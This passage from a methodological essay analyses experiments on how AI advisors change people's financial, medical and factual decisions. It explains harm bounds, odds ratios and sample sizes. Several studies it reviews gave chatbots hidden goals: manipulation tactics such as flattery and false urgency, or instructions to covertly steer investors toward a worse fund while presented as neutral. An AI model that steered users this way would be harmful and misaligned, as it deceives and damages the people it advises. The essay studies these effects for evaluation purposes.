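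Their earlier analysis had the same pattern. It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The average g for people assisted by AI was 0.64 compared with people alone, and −0.23 compared with whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The latter average was −0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, which are closest to the decisions at issue here.

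In that analysis, the combination did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why the combination did so well on the birds and less well on the reviews.

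There are several reasons not to read the 2026 averages as facts about any particular advisor:

- Results varied widely, and the researchers attribute more than 90% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance.
- Small experiments tended to find larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small experiments go unpublished.
- The figure of −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, and excluding the outliers among them reduces it to −0.20.
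- AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

The synergy benchmark is also slightly too strict. When the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment does so partly by luck. Comparing the combination with that higher score makes the combination look a little worse than it is.

These averages also don't measure harm. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as correct decisions, and we can't tell from an average gain of 0.53 how many people chose a bad option. The experiments tested people and AI working on a task together, so they provide little evidence about an advisor with a product to promote. "People alone" may also be a weaker comparison group than the Oxford control group, which could search the web, so a chatbot could easily beat people alone but only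 match the Oxford group.

### Neutral and human advisors

Researchers can measure the effect of a hidden goal by comparing an advisor that has one with a neutral advisor, as Sabour and colleagues did. People in both groups talk to an AI system, so any difference between the groups comes from the system's instructions, not from chatting with it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) matched its three groups closely. All of them used the same interface in the Google Health app to prepare for a doctor's visit, and only the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) differed.

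Comparing an advisor that has a hidden goal with a neutral one cancels out any effect the two share. An advisor with neutral instructions can still cause harm, for instance by agreeing too readily with a bad idea. Suppose 30% of people choose badly with no advice, 40% with a neutral advisor and 45% with one that has a hidden goal. The hidden goal adds 5 percentage points, but using that advisor instead of deciding alone adds 15. A company that compared only its two chatbots would miss the other 10.

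The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues compared groups that received AI advice, human advice or no advice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The AI advisor was ChatGPT-5.5. Its instructions explained the lottery, included an example in which a winner kept £50 and donated £47, and limited it to discussing the donation decision. The human advisors were other participants who read nearly the same explanation. Neither kind of advisor had a particular amount to promote.

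People donated £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. The averages and the test statistic imply that people donated £4.60 less with AI advice than with no advice, with a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about £8, which is more than a quarter of the average donation without advice. The results therefore make a very large effect unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a drop of £3 or £4. The researchers' Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for no difference between these two groups.

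The comparison with the no-advice group has another problem. People in the two advice groups stated a preference before the conversation, while people without advice decided only once. If stating a preference makes people more or less generous, the comparison mixes that effect with the effect of the advice. Asking everyone to state a preference before deciding would have avoided this.

The first answers did make the comparison between AI and human advice more precise. The published results imply that they accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation in final donations within the two groups. Adjusting for them nearly halves the uncertainty, and Maier and colleagues still found no significant difference. This is better evidence than the comparison with no advice, but it concerns averages, and a few people changed their donation by more than £50 after talking to one of the advisors.

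The human advisors also wrote less than the AI, averaging 64.5 words per conversation compared with 525, and named an amount less often, in a third of conversations rather than nearly two-thirds. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had, but repeating the analysis with only those who believed it gave the same result for donations. The human advisors were strangers with no special knowledge of charities, so the result may not hold for a friend or a professional. Researchers can also give human advisors a reason to steer people, as Greubel and colleagues did with fund advisors who had money at stake.

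When the human and AI advisors suggested an amount, both suggested about £36 on average. But when Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Anyone who had tested only the AI's own decisions would have expected it to push people towards giving everything away.

Simulated users don't solve this problem either. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, doing far better than real people on both measures. They also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios than real people did.

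### The same person before the advice

In the judge–advisor sequence, each person answers a question, receives advice, and then revises the answer. Researchers can compare each person's answers before and after the advice, so differences in background between people matter less. However, people may change their answers for reasons other than the advice.

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, used this design with 600 people in Germany in March 2024. Each participant read one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients and decided whether the case needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only treatment at home. Participants then saw advice from a randomly assigned tool, either ChatGPT or the symptom-assessment app Ada, and decided again. A correct final answer earned a bonus of 6 cents. The study had no group that answered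 twice without advice.

The researchers entered the symptoms beforehand and showed everyone the resulting screens, so participants did not use the tools themselves. This design tests only what people do with the advice. It removes the first problem in the Oxford study, where people left out important details.

With Ada, the share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, it went from 54.8% to 54.2%. It is tempting to conclude that Ada improved decisions by 11.3 points and that ChatGPT did nothing. But what the trial measured is

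change in accuracy = effect of the advice + effect of answering twice

People might do better on a second attempt because they reconsider the symptoms or notice something they had missed, or worse because being asked again makes them doubt a correct answer. If answering twice adds nothing, the effects of the advice are 11.3 points for Ada and −0.6 for ChatGPT. If it adds 4 points, the effects are 7.3 and −4.6, and ChatGPT made decisions worse. We can't tell which estimates are right without a group that answered twice and saw no advice.

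The random assignment supports a comparison between the tools. The change in the Ada group was 11.9 points better than in the ChatGPT group, and any effect of answering twice would not alter this difference if it was the same in both groups. The trial is therefore good evidence that Ada's advice helped more than ChatGPT's, but weaker evidence for Kopka and colleagues' conclusion that people decide better with Ada than on their own.

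That conclusion is still plausible. The survey took about four minutes, which left little time for second thoughts. The improvement was concentrated in cases that people could treat at home. With Ada, participants recognised 36.9% of these cases, up from 13.1%, while with ChatGPT they recognised 8.1%, down from 16.3%. A general benefit from answering twice would not explain why recognition rose with one tool and fell with the other. Most of the difference between the tools must come from the advice, although the exact benefit of Ada remains uncertain.

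The home-treatment cases also show that ChatGPT's advice affected people's choices, even though overall accuracy barely changed. Of the 50 people who changed their minds after seeing it, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care. More people also recognised the emergencies, but there were too few of those cases to be sure of an improvement.

The problem gets worse when researchers look only at people whose first answer was wrong. In the Ada group, 170 people started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice, and 63 of them switched to the right answer. Some may have been guessing. A person who guesses wrong among three options and then picks one of the other two at random will be right half the time, with no help from the advice. People who start with a lucky guess can likewise switch to a wrong answer by chance. A study that counts every such switch as harm from the advisor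 will find some harm even when the advisor has no effect.

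## From individual choices to a rate of harm

In their trial of three chatbots, Sabour and colleagues counted how often people changed their minds, so the harm rates depend on which changes they counted. They gave each participant three scenarios, either about purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop) or about emotional trouble (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). For each scenario, participants rated one good option and three harmful ones on a ten-point scale, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

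All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's results from a short personality test. Under its instructions, the directed advisor earned 100 points if the user ended up with the harmful option it was promoting, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third chatbot had the same points system plus a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

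### Counting shifts

The researchers treated the option that a participant rated highest as her choice. They then compared her choices before and after the conversation and put each pair into one of four categories:

- **Positive shift:** she moved from a harmful option to the good one. If she had rated several options equally highest, keeping the good one and dropping a harmful one also counted.
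- **No change, optimal:** she kept her choice, and it included the good option.
- **No change, harmful:** she kept a harmful choice.
- **Negative shift:** she moved from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

The table gives the percentage of choices in each category. The last row adds the two categories that end on a harmful option.

| | Finance: neutral | Finance: directed | Finance: directed with tactics | Emotional: neutral | Emotional: directed | Emotional: directed with tactics |
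|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive shift | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| No change, optimal | 16.7 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| No change, harmful | 23.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| Negative shift | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Harmful final choice | 51.7 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 34.2 | 63.1 | 60.2 |

The rate of negative shifts measures how often people's preferences change for the worse, not how often they make harmful decisions. If someone first prefers a fitness tracker she can't afford, and then one that doesn't exist, that counts as a negative shift even though she chose badly both times. If she prefers the non-existent tracker throughout, it doesn't count. With the neutral advisor, 28.3% of financial choices were negative shifts, but 51.7% ended on a harmful option.

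The difference between the groups is nearly the same whether we count negative shifts or harmful final choices, because similar shares of people in every group stuck with a harmful option. In finance, the directed advisor's rate is about 33 percentage points above the neutral advisor's on both measures. In the emotional scenarios, the gap is 29 or 30 points, depending on the measure.

The February 2025 version of the paper gives two sets of financial figures. The abstract reports negative shifts at 62.3% with the directed advisor and 35.8% with the neutral one, while the results section reports 61.4% and 28.3%. The four categories should add up to 100%, but the neutral advisor's would total 107.5% with the abstract's 35.8%.

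The reported effect size gives a second check. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2·arcsin√p₁ − 2·arcsin√p₂

The results section's proportions, 0.614 and 0.283, give a Cohen's h of 1.80 − 1.12 = 0.68, which matches the value in the paper. The abstract's figures give 1.82 − 1.28 = 0.54, so the results section's figures are the ones to use.

The arcsine in the formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a difference of 5 points gives a larger h there than it does around 50%. This is why the emotional scenarios also have an h of 0.68, although their gap is a few points smaller. Cohen's h is useful for planning a study, but readers can't tell from it how many more people chose badly.

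Sabour and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the neutral advisor caused any of the negative shifts in its own group. Some people would probably have changed their ratings on a second look anyway. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may also have contributed. The neutral advisor may equally have helped people. In finance, the average rating of the good option rose from 6.2 to 7.2 after people talked to it. If it did help, the 33-point gap includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from the directed advisor, so it overstates how much worse people did with the directed advisor than they would have done alone.

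Counting shifts also doesn't show how strongly people changed their minds. A person who ends up rating the good option 7 and the promoted option 8 counts the same as one who has come to reject the good option completely. In the emotional scenarios, people who talked to the directed advisor liked the good option almost as much as before (6.9, then 6.7), while their rating of the option it promoted rose from 5.8 to 7.2.

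The choices were also hypothetical. The top tenth of participants earned a small bonus for the quality of their dialogue and for finishing on time, but unlike in the fund study, participants earned nothing for choosing well. Hypothetical choices would distort the gap between the groups only if real consequences changed how much the chatbots influenced people.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

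Many trials report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For example, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an adjusted odds ratio of 7.0 as its main result. Students' answers were correct 77.5% of the time with ChatGPT and 32.4% without it, a difference of 45 percentage points. Each group had 34 students, who each diagnosed three cases and could use ordinary resources such as search engines.

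The odds of a correct diagnosis were 77.5 / 22.5 = 3.4 with ChatGPT and 32.4 / 67.6 = 0.48 without it, a ratio of about 7.2. Adjusting for age, gender and the fact that each student gave three answers changed the ratio only slightly. The adjusted ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 14.4.

An odds ratio of 7 doesn't mean that students with ChatGPT were seven times as likely to be right. They were right 2.4 times as often. The same odds ratio can also stand for very different changes, depending on how well people do without help:

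| Correct without help | Correct with help, if the odds ratio is 7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6% | 5.6 points |
| 32.4% | 77.0% | 44.6 points |
| 90% | 98.4% | 8.4 points |

Researchers use odds ratios because standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them. The difference in percentage points is more useful to anyone deciding whether to use an advisor, because it is the number of additional people out of 100 who would choose well or badly. A study that reports an odds ratio should also give both groups' percentages.

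Even a difference of 45 points can hide harm. One of the three cases was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Of the 34 students in the ChatGPT group, 25 diagnosed her correctly before using ChatGPT, but only 18 did afterwards. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that starts in childhood, and the number of students giving that diagnosis rose from one to 13.

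The other two cases, the rare blood-vessel disease and lupus, more than made up for this. For lupus, the paper repeats the overall figures of 77.5% and 32.4%. This must be a mistake, because no whole number of students out of 34 equals 77.5%. The totals imply that about 94% of students were right with ChatGPT and 41% without it.

### People helped and people harmed

An advisor can also harm some people and help others with the same decision. The difference between two groups gives only the net result.

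Suppose 45% of people choose badly with an advisor and 35% choose badly without one. Everyone then belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Without the advisor | With the advisor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | Good choice | Bad choice | H |
| Helped | Bad choice | Good choice | P |
| Bad either way | Bad choice | Bad choice | B |
| Good either way | Good choice | Good choice | G |

People who choose badly with the advisor are either harmed by it or would choose badly anyway, so H + B = 45%. People who choose badly without it either would have been helped by it or would choose badly anyway, so P + B = 35%. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the net effect, H − P = 10%. The experiment measures this difference, but not H or P separately.

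To find H, we would need to know B. B could be anywhere from zero to 35%; it can't be higher because everyone of that type chooses badly without the advisor. Since H = 45% − B, the share of people harmed is between 10% and 45%. The advisor could be harming 10% of people and helping nobody, or at the other extreme harming 45% and helping 35%.

In general, if b₁ is the harmful-decision rate with the advisor and b₀ the rate without it, then

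max(0, b₁ − b₀) ≤ H ≤ min(b₁, 1 − b₀)

A person is harmed if she chooses badly with the advisor but would have chosen well without it. H therefore can't exceed b₁, the share of people who choose badly with the advisor, or 1 − b₀, the share who would choose well without it.

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves that they are sharp when there are two groups and two possible outcomes, which means they can't be narrowed using the two rates alone. A larger sample makes the estimates of b₁ and b₀ more precise, but it still shows each person in only one of the two conditions. According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), a randomised trial can reveal the share of people who benefit only under strong, untestable assumptions, though people often believe otherwise.

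A net effect of zero can therefore hide a lot of harm. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website that has a 50% click rate with both its old version and a new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and vice versa. Kallus concludes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

The bounds can still be informative. In the fund study, 65.6% of people chose badly after talking to the chatbot that promoted the worse fund, compared with 36.3% of those who got no advice, so this chatbot harmed between 29.3% and 63.7% of people. The one that promoted the better fund harmed at most 12.8%, the share who chose badly after talking to it. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, using the directed advisor instead of the neutral one made between 33% and 48% of choices worse. These ranges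 ignore sampling error, which would widen them.

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that the true share reaches either limit only in extreme circumstances. A chatbot that promotes the worse option probably helps few people, which would put H near the lower limit. But it might help some, such as people who distrust it and do the opposite of what it recommends.

### What a first answer adds

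Researchers can narrow the range by dividing people into groups that they expect to respond differently. Kallus calculates the bounds within each group and then averages them. The resulting range is never wider than the original and is often much narrower. Grouping people by the answers they give before any advice works particularly well because those answers are closely related to what they would have chosen without the advisor.

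To see how much it can help, suppose the rates are again 45% and 35%, and 60 of every 100 people start with a good answer. People without an advisor also answer twice.

| First answer | People | Final choice bad without the advisor | Final choice bad with the advisor | Harmed by the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 3 | 15 | 12 to 15 |
| Bad | 40 | 32 | 30 | 0 to 8 |
| All | 100 | 35 | 45 | 12 to 23 |

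Of the 60 people with a good first answer, 15 went wrong with the advisor and 3 would have gone wrong without it, so the advisor must have harmed at least 12 of those 15. Of the 40 people with a bad first answer, 8 would have corrected it without the advisor, so the advisor can have harmed at most 8 of them. The possible share of all 100 people harmed narrows from 10–45% to 12–23%.

First answers also show when one group happened to start ahead. In the rheumatology trial, 73.5% of the ChatGPT group got the rheumatoid arthritis case right before they used ChatGPT, when they had the same resources as the other group, and 52.9% got it right afterwards. In the group without ChatGPT, 55.9% were right, so comparing the groups without the first answers would hide most of this drop. With 34 students in each group, such a difference in starting points can easily arise by chance.

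However, asking people for a first answer can change what they do next. They may defend that answer, but they may also examine the options more carefully and have better questions ready for the chatbot. Only the ChatGPT group gave first answers in the rheumatology trial, so the overall difference of 45 points includes any benefit from answering twice. These students also spent an average of 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 for the other students. A second attempt is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because none of the other students recognised the blood-vessel disease.

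Researchers can measure the effect of asking for a first answer by asking a random half of the people in each group. The other half go straight to the advisor or to the decision. If the advisor's effect is 10 points among people who gave a first answer and 16 among people who didn't, asking for one has weakened the advisor's influence. This design needs more participants because researchers have to compare two uncertain effects.

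### Several choices by one person

Participants often make several choices, and one person's choices tend to be similar. For example, a trusting person who is given three scenarios may follow a chatbot's advice in all of them, so her second and third choices add less information than choices by two new people would.

The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of choices per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between choices by the same person. If ρ is 0, a person's choices are no more alike than choices by different people. If ρ is 1, we can predict all of a person's choices from the first. Dividing the total number of choices by the design effect gives the number of independent choices that would be equally informative.

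Sabour and colleagues analysed 699 choices by 233 people. Their main tests and sample-size calculation treated the choices as independent. If ρ, the correlation between choices by the same person, were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the 120 financial choices in the neutral group would carry about as much information as 86 independent ones.

This doesn't threaten the main result. The gap in negative shifts in finance was 5.1 times its standard error, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as statistically significant. Even if ρ were 1 and the design effect 3, the gap would be 2.9 times its standard error. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for repeated choices and found large effects of both directed advisors.

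Some of the smaller findings are less certain. In the emotional scenarios, people with the neutral advisor made more positive shifts than people whose advisor had a list of tactics (28.2% vs. 13.0%). If ρ were 0.5, this difference would no longer be significant after the researchers' correction for three comparisons.

Choices about the same scenario also resemble one another. Everyone in the financial groups judged the same three purchases, so recruiting more people would not show whether the results hold for a pension or a used car. In the rheumatology trial, ChatGPT's effect ranged from a gain of 85 points on one case to a loss of 3 on another. A different set of three cases could have produced a very different average.

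### How many people a study needs

The smaller the difference that researchers want to detect, the more choices they need. For two groups with harmful-decision rates p₁ and p₂, a common formula for the number of independent choices per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. For rates of 28% and 38%,

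n = 7.84 × (0.2016 + 0.2356) / 0.01 ≈ 343

If each person makes three choices and ρ is 0.2, researchers need 343 × 1.4 ≈ 480 choices per group, which takes 160 people. Repeated choices still lower the cost of recruitment, because each group needs 160 people instead of 343. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10, with rates of 28% and 33%, would take more than 1,300 independent choices per group.

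The trial by Sabour and colleagues had between 37 and 41 people in each group. With a rate of 28% in the neutral group, a trial of this size can reliably detect a difference of about 17 points if all choices are independent, or about 21 if ρ is 0.2. The observed gap of 33 points was well above both. The two directed advisors had nearly identical results, but the trial could have missed a moderate effect of the added tactics.

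### People who ignore the advisor or leave

In both trials, people assigned to a chatbot had to use it. The rheumatology students had to enter their prompt again if they had left out part of the case. Outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot, as they can in some experiments.

Suppose researchers offer a chatbot to one group and 60% of its members use it. Of the users, 47% choose badly, compared with 32% of the non-users. The users may have been less sure of themselves to begin with, so the researchers can't assume that the chatbot caused the 15-point difference.

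The sound comparison, called an intention-to-treat analysis, is between everyone who had the offer and everyone who didn't. The harmful-decision rate in the group with the offer is 0.6 × 47% + 0.4 × 32% = 41%. If the rate in the group without the offer is 35%, the offer raised it by 6 percentage points.

Researchers can also estimate the effect on users if they further assume that the offer made no difference to people who ignored it and that nobody in the other group used the chatbot. The whole effect of 6 points then comes from 60% of the group, so the effect on users is 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot needs this figure, but a company deciding whether to add one to its website needs the 6-point figure.

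People who leave a study cause a similar problem. If suspicious participants quit when a directed advisor becomes pushy, those who remain are unusually trusting, and the advisor looks more influential than it is. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each group after assignment and at what stage.

Sabour and colleagues started with 326 people. They report that 72 left after the opening survey and 12 failed an attention check. That would leave 242, but they report that 252 finished the study. They then excluded 19 for breaking the guidelines, leaving 233.

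People who left before the researchers assigned them to a chatbot can't have biased the comparison. The 19 exclusions are more concerning because these people had already talked to their chatbots, and the published counts don't show which groups they came from. In the worst case, all 19 were in the financial scenarios, those with the neutral advisor made only negative shifts, and those with the directed advisor made none. Including them would then cut the gap from 33 points to about 7. Nothing suggests this happened, but a breakdown by group would have resolved the question.

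### Several outcomes

Researchers usually measure more than one outcome. They may also record participants' confidence or how often participants decline to answer, and they may look for types of people who are especially easy to influence. Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If researchers run 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold and no effect is real, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

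Sabour and colleagues tested whether 27 characteristics of the participants and their circumstances, such as age, personality and trust in AI, predicted shifts. They tested each characteristic separately in the financial and emotional scenarios, for a total of 54 tests. If none of the characteristics mattered, we would expect two or three significant results by chance, and they found two. Low self-esteem was associated with worse shifts in the financial scenarios, and a sense of obligation to return favours was associated with better shifts in the emotional ones. Another study could test these associations, but they are not good evidence that such people are easier or harder to manipulate.

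The usual safeguard is to name one main outcome before collecting any data. The plan for the rheumatology trial was registered in December 2024, and the first student joined in January 2025. The main outcome was the share of first-choice diagnoses that were correct, which was 45 percentage points higher for students with ChatGPT. If diagnoses that were wrong but plausible also count as successes, the students with ChatGPT succeeded in 86.3% of their answers and the others in 77.5%, a difference of 9 points.

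## Controlling whether the advice is right or wrong

An advisor that is right 95% of the time gives researchers very little bad advice to study. If 300 people each make one decision with its help, only about 15 get a wrong recommendation. If 5 of those 15 choose well anyway, the margin of error on that share is about 24 percentage points either way, so researchers learn almost nothing about how the advisor's mistakes affect people. The average quality of all 300 decisions could still look excellent, because 285 people got good advice.

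A larger sample would shrink the margin of error, but it wouldn't make the AI's mistakes random. AI systems tend to make mistakes on hard questions, which people often find hard too. If people choose worse when the advice is wrong, part of the difference may come from the difficulty of the questions.

Researchers therefore control the quality of the advice. They can instruct a chatbot to recommend the worse option, choose questions that the AI system gets wrong, or decide which of its real mistakes people see.

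### A chatbot that promotes the better or the worse fund

In their fund study, Greubel and colleagues randomly assigned the advisor to promote either the better fund or the worse one. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 chose a fund, and the other 1,400 acted as human advisors or represented a bank.

One group of investors had no advice. Another talked to a chatbot that the researchers introduced only as an AI advisor. For a third group, the researchers presented the same chatbot as a service of the investor's bank, and the participant who represented the bank earned £2.50 if the investor picked the promoted fund. A fourth group talked to another participant, who had no special training and earned the same commission. A smaller, exploratory group talked to people who gave their job as financial advisor. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

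| Advisor | Investors | Advisor promoted the better fund | Advisor promoted the worse fund | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (63.7% chose the better fund) | 300 | – | – | – |
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 600 | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 600 | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| Lay human advisor | 600 | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Professional human advisor | 200 | 82.2 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

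Telling investors about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Lay advisors moved people much less than the chatbot did. Professional advisors came closer to the chatbot's effect, and when they promoted the worse fund, their results did not differ significantly from the chatbot's.

The researchers had less control over the human advisors than over the chatbot. They paid people to promote a fund, but an advisor could still take the investor's side or misunderstand the fees. They instructed the chatbot never to deviate from its assigned fund. Some of the gap between human and AI advice may therefore come from how consistently each promoted the fund, although both made clear recommendations at similar rates.

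The researchers presented the chatbot as "neutral" but instructed it to "subtly steer" investors who seemed undecided or asked for a recommendation. It also had to keep its answers to three short sentences and avoid calculations unless someone asked for a simple one. Nobody in the experiment received undirected AI advice, so we can't tell how well people would have chosen with a chatbot that was free to compare the funds honestly.

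The model would probably have recommended the right fund if it hadn't been told to promote one. Before the experiment, the researchers gave it 1,000 randomly drawn payments and asked it only to identify the better provider, and it was right 99% of the time. But people might respond differently to an honest comparison than to a chatbot that favours one fund, even if both recommend the same one.

### How often the advice has to be right

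Because the experiment measured the effects of both good and bad advice, we can work out how accurate such an advisor has to be before it helps people on average. Suppose the neutrally presented chatbot promotes the better fund with probability r and the worse fund the rest of the time. Then:

percentage choosing the better fund = 87.2 × r + 34.4 × (1 − r)

The chatbot helps if this is more than 63.7%, the figure without advice. Rearranging gives

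r > (63.7 − 34.4) / (87.2 − 34.4) = 29.3 / 52.8 ≈ 0.555

To improve choices on average, the chatbot has to promote the better fund in more than about 55.5% of conversations. The threshold is above one half because bad advice worsened choices more (29.3 points) than good advice improved them (about 23.5 points). Most people already chose well without help, so their choices had more room to get worse than to improve.

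If everyone did whatever the chatbot recommended, the share choosing well would be r, and the threshold would be 63.7%, because the chatbot would have to be right more often than the people it advised. The threshold would be the same if some people followed it blindly and the rest ignored it. The estimate of 55.5% is lower, which suggests that people followed good advice a little more readily than bad, but the difference is barely larger than chance would produce.

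An advisor with less influence doesn't necessarily have a lower threshold, because it does less good as well as less harm. The same calculation gives 0.48 for the lay advisors, not far below the chatbot's figure, though they influenced people much less.

The threshold of 0.555 is also uncertain. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 0.44 to 0.67, and adjusting for differences between the groups raises the threshold to 0.58. The calculation counts every choice of the worse fund equally, however little it costs the investor.

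A more serious assumption is that bad advice is equally likely to reach every kind of investor. Provider A was better for payments of up to 66 units, and provider B, with the lower management fee, for larger ones. People with small payments needed far more help than people with large ones:

| Payment | Better provider | No advice | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
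| 15 to 66 units | A | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 0.21 |
| 67 to 100 units | B | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 0.84 |

Without advice, most people in both groups chose provider B. Greubel and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for the lower management fee, which leads to the right choice for large payments but the wrong one for small payments. An advisor that was right 70% of the time would greatly help people with small payments but harm those with large ones.

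In practice, a firm is more likely to promote the product that earns it the most than to pick one at random. If its chatbot recommended provider A to everyone, the advice would be right for about 43% of investors in the four main groups. If we weight the figures in the table accordingly, about 60% of investors would choose well with this chatbot, compared with 62% without advice and 61% with a chatbot that always recommended B.

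The chatbot that always promoted A would raise good choices by 46 percentage points among people with small payments and lower them by 39 points among people with large payments. An evaluator who looked only at the overall harmful-decision rate would find almost no effect. Researchers who evaluate a real advisor therefore need to know who gets its bad advice, as well as how often it gives bad advice.

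The calculation also assumes that people respond to a recommendation the same way however accurate the advisor is. That is reasonable for a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, but people who use an advisor repeatedly may learn how much to trust it.

### Questions that the AI gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied only the effects of bad advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model that almost always got these questions wrong.

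Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a group with AI advice. In the first experiment, people in this group could send each question to the model. In the next three, they could ask to see one of three replies stored from the first experiment. In the last experiment, a stored reply appeared automatically next to each question.

Access to the AI made people much less likely to answer "I don't know". In the first experiment, people without the AI gave that answer to 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it did so for 6%. In the second experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

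The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the percentage of the six questions that people declined or answered correctly.

| Experiment | Outcome | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
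| Third: AI on request | Declined | 17.3 | 1.4 | 21.1 | 1.8 |
| | Correct | 27.6 | 10.0 | 33.4 | 17.3 |
| Fourth: AI on request, payment reminders | Declined | 31.7 | 1.7 | 40.7 | 7.8 |
| | Correct | 27.8 | 10.5 | 26.9 | 16.0 |
| Fifth: AI shown automatically | Declined | 34.5 | 1.2 | 39.3 | 7.1 |
| | Correct | 27.1 | 7.2 | 27.1 | 14.3 |

All the remaining answers were wrong. In the fourth experiment, AI advice raised the share of wrong answers from about 41% to 88% among unpaid participants, and from 32% to 76% among paid participants. Under the payment rule, a person should answer only if she is more than 50% likely to be right. Over the six questions, the paid group without AI lost an average of about 3 cents, while the paid group with AI lost about 36 cents.

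People who lost money this way were still confident. Only the third experiment measured confidence. Unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while paid participants rated theirs at 37.7 and 73.5. Some of the increase comes from counting ratings for questions that people declined to answer, which they did more often without AI. But this can't explain much of it, because even if all those ratings had been zero, the unpaid group without AI would have averaged only about 36 on the questions it answered.

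Payment made people somewhat less willing to rely on the AI. When they could choose whether to consult it, they did so on 4.93 questions instead of 5.44 in the third experiment and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the fourth. Their answers also became more accurate, but they still did much worse than people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that AI access would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence of the weakening. In the fourth experiment, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. The ratios show a much larger effect with AI, where payment made people decline more than four times as often, compared with 1.3 times as often without AI. The researchers' conclusion that payment and AI access "operated largely independently" therefore depends on whether the effect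 is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

The stored replies were also not all wrong. One of the 18 gave the turtle's colour as green, which the researchers' answer key accepts. Another described a football team's shirts as white with blue trim, and the key accepts "white" for that question. Someone who copied every reply would score about 6%, or 11% if the marker accepted the shirt answer. Without payment, the AI groups in these three experiments scored between 7.2% and 10.5%, which is about what we'd expect if people copied almost everything.

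### Could following the AI have been sensible?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because the advice was usually wrong. That would follow if participants had known how unreliable the tool was, but the researchers report no warning about its accuracy and no feedback after each answer, and they never showed participants the model's name. Participants also saw at most one stored reply per question, so they couldn't notice that the model gave three different answers.

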